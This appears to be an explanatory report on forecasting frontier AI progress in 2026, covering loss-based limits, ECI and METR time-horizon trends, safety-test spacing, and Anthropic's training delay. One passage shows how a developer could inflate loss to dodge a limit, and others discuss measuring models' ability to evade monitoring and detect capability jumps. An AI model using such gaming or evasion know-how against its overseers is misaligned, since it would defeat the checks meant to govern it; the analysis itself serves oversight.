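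Because loss is predictable, a company could also calculate before training whether a planned model would cross the limit, and change the plan if so. A test of abilities, by contrast, needs a trained model.

Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Developers can change the figure by altering the training or the test format. A limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

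The second drawback is larger than it may seem. Suppose a developer alters a model so that it gives every real token 10% less probability and assigns the remainder to a meaningless token that never appears in text. With the meaningless token blocked, the model would answer exactly as before, but its loss would rise by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. That is most of the difference in loss between GPT-4.5 and the model that produced the mathematics results. In Ivanov's even simpler example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, no matter how capable it is.

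An inspector could catch tricks this crude, but would find it harder to spot an honest difference in training text or token lists. The drawback involving reinforcement learning is harder to fix. If Ivanov's result holds for the leading companies, a strict limit on loss would cut progress to about half its present speed. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else, so progress might be faster than that. Ivanov points out that half speed may still be better than full speed, and could even be the right speed.

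Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed loss "and other measurements". The two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss. Kaplan wants to combine loss with measures of general ability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers also publish how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their compute. Those figures would help outsiders follow the pace of development, though most describe existing models.

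### Extending three trends

A forecaster outside the companies usually has only dates and scores. The simplest method is to draw a line through past results and extend it. The table shows the results of this method for loss, the ECI, and METR's time horizon (the length of task that an agent completes half the time).

| Measure | Forecast from the earlier trend | Outcome | How late the forecast was |
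|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in OpenAI's loss, February to November 2026 | 0.017 | about 0.12 | about 4½ years |
| Best public ECI score, September 2026 | 164.3 | 166 | 1½ months |
| METR's time horizon, April 2026 | 3 hours | at least 16 hours | at least 16 months |

The last column gives how much longer the old trend would have taken to reach the actual result.

The loss forecast was wrong because the rate at which loss falls changed. A developer would have done much better, since it can fit loss to compute and knows how much compute it will use. An outsider's forecast depends heavily on which trend line is used. Loss would take five or six months to fall from 0.76 to OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70 at the new rate, and about three years at the old one.

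The ECI forecast is a straight line fitted to the scores of the 11 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and March 2026. The line rises 13.4 points a year. It predicts 161.1 for 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. It predicts 164.3 for 3 September, and Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Both models beat the forecast by less than the margin of error on a single model's score.

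This test benefits somewhat from hindsight because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in, but figures from the time forecast equally well. An earlier Epoch AI analysis scored Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154, and Epoch AI put the trend at about 15 points a year. Extending that trend to GPT-6 Astra's release date gives 165.9.

The line through March has since fallen further behind the best scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists a best score of 173, which no model had reached in October. The line gives less than 168 for early December, which puts it about five months of progress behind. The larger gap may reflect the start of an acceleration or one unusually good result. Epoch AI's forecast, which included models up to June, gave a 90% interval of 165 to 175 for the same date.

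An earlier change in methods caused a much larger forecasting error. The best models without reasoning had improved by about 6 ECI points a year. Extending that trend to August 2025 gives a score of about 138, but GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast on three measures of ability, while a fourth showed no acceleration. The ECI has been easy to forecast since then because developers have kept improving the same general approach.

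An accurate ECI forecast also leaves out most of what people want to know about a new model. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September, but it scored 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The index rose by about 7 points in that time, which would not have helped anyone predict the change. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

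Epoch AI also requires results on at least four benchmarks before it scores a model. The public trend therefore excludes most models that companies keep to themselves. Mythos Preview, for example, is not among Epoch AI's record-setters.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is easier to interpret than the ECI because it is measured in hours of human work. METR's 2025 paper put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, Mythos Preview, which came 13 months later, would have had a horizon of about three hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate that it was "at least" 16 hours.

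The 2025 paper suggested that the trend might be speeding up, and Epoch AI later found that it became 40% faster in October 2024. Even at that rate, the horizon would be only about five hours. To reach 16 hours, it must have doubled about every three months.

METR could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview because the model was at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to prepare because people have to do them first to establish how long they take. Most of METR's tasks are also in software, and a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. To predict when an agent will be able to do a week's work reliably, forecasters have to extend the trend beyond the tasks used to measure it.

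Ordinary benchmarks also can't measure further improvement once models score close to 100%. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles.

### The AI Futures Project's update

Some questions, such as when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers, have no trend line to extend. For these, forecasters have to use judgement to combine several kinds of evidence. Their record on benchmarks has improved since Steinhardt's first contest, but they still underestimated progress in security competitions in 2025 by 20 percentage points.

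The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors say that AI able to replace the best AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029, so every author's median estimate is now at least a year earlier. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

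The main evidence for faster progress is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Such a speed-up would make forecasts based on past trends too slow. If AI doubled the pace of research, a year's expected progress would take six months, and the better models might then speed up research again.

Outsiders can hardly check estimates of this kind. Five days before the update, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on unusual access to the company. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how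 to combine it.

Todd had earlier judged, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. Coding takes up only part of a researcher's time, and experiments still need compute. If half the work of building a model becomes ten times faster and the rest doesn't, the whole job takes 55% as long, so progress is less than twice as fast.

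The AI Futures forecasters know the field well, but they rely on one main piece of evidence, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for a date in 2027 than agreement among people using separate evidence would be.

### Why Gemini 4 Argon scored above trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up from AI as of October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal index of ability had risen steadily until Gemini 4 Argon, which scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more compute and a larger organisational investment.

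Mantell and Stewart report that Argon scored 166 on the ECI, level with Claude Fable 5.1. That was close to the trend for the best models from any company. Google's own earlier pace would have given about 162 by late October, based on a line from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. That line uses only two models, but it suggests that Google gained about four points on the leaders.

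If a company's new model scores higher than expected, one new point on a chart can't show whether the cause was more compute and staff or AI that sped up the research. Forecasters should treat the two cases differently. In the first, the company has to increase compute and staff again to keep up the faster pace. In the second, the AI could sustain the pace by itself.

Google's account has also been inconsistent. The News International reported that in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may refer to different periods or use different definitions. Until Google publishes the measurements behind them, Argon is weak evidence for either view.

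### How developers space their safety tests

A thorough test for dangerous abilities takes experts a long time, so developers can't repeat it after every small change to a model. The first safety frameworks spaced the tests by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required a test at every fourfold increase, OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of the same year required one at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 aimed for one at every sixfold increase.

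The reasoning comes from scaling laws. If ability grows fairly smoothly with effective compute, a small enough increase can't take a model from clearly safe to dangerous. Training compute is growing fourfold a year and methods are becoming three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes nearly seven months.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a maximum of three months between tests, to catch improvements made after pretraining. Anthropic later extended its limit to six months. A time limit is needed because a developer that tested GPT-4o and then waited for pretraining loss to fall before testing again would have skipped o3. In principle, effective compute should include gains from reinforcement learning, but a developer has to test a model to measure them.

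Developers that test their models at intervals need a safety margin, because a model may become dangerous between tests. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models improved by about 13.6 points a year on the company's index. At that rate, with six months between tests, Anthropic would need to act when a model is within 6.8 points of a dangerous level. A jump like Mythos Preview's would add 5.8 points to the six-month improvement, so a margin based on the earlier trend would be too small and would have to be almost doubled.

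A margin in index points helps only if the developer knows which score corresponds to which danger. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests for such thresholds would detect a step change in advance.

Tests of a finished model can detect a jump in capability after it has happened, provided the tasks are hard enough and the testers get the model to show what it can do. To warn of a jump in advance, testers need a measurement that changes earlier, such as the number of steps a model completes in a simulated attack, its success rate over hundreds of attempts, or the results of copies saved during training. These measurements work best for tasks with steps that people can list and score, and help much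 less with an ability that nobody has thought to test.

Allowing time before release helps with both problems. If a developer starts using a model internally the day it finishes training, staff may have already begun to rely on it by the time it fails a test. If the developer waits, it can test the finished model before deciding whether to use it.

### What Anthropic's delay could buy

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse.

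At Anthropic's earlier rate, a six-week delay equals about 1.6 points of progress, roughly the error in the ECI forecast for September. But a training run that starts six weeks late may delay the model by less than six weeks. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the later run needs about 12% less compute for the same result. A four-month run would then take two weeks less than planned, so the model would arrive about four weeks late.

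The AI Futures Project expects the training delay to have an even smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* estimates a median postponement of two to three days. Continued research recovers some of the lost time, and Anthropic's competitors don't have to wait.

The delay may be more useful as preparation time. Staff can fix security weaknesses before there is a stronger model to steal, and write harder tests before models reach the top scores on the old ones. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month testing interval. That is enough for useful work if the company already knows what to fix, but it is unlikely to be enough to develop a new method of detecting abilities that nobody has anticipated.

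Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Its safety review before wide internal use of Mythos Preview took 24 hours. The longer wait gives testers more time to find unexpected abilities before Anthropic uses the model to help build its successor, although they will be testing a model that already exists.

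One company's restraint can't set the pace for the others. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also proposes principles for legislation, including required risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. To enforce such a limit, governments would need a measure of progress that companies can't easily manipulate and that still works when training methods change.
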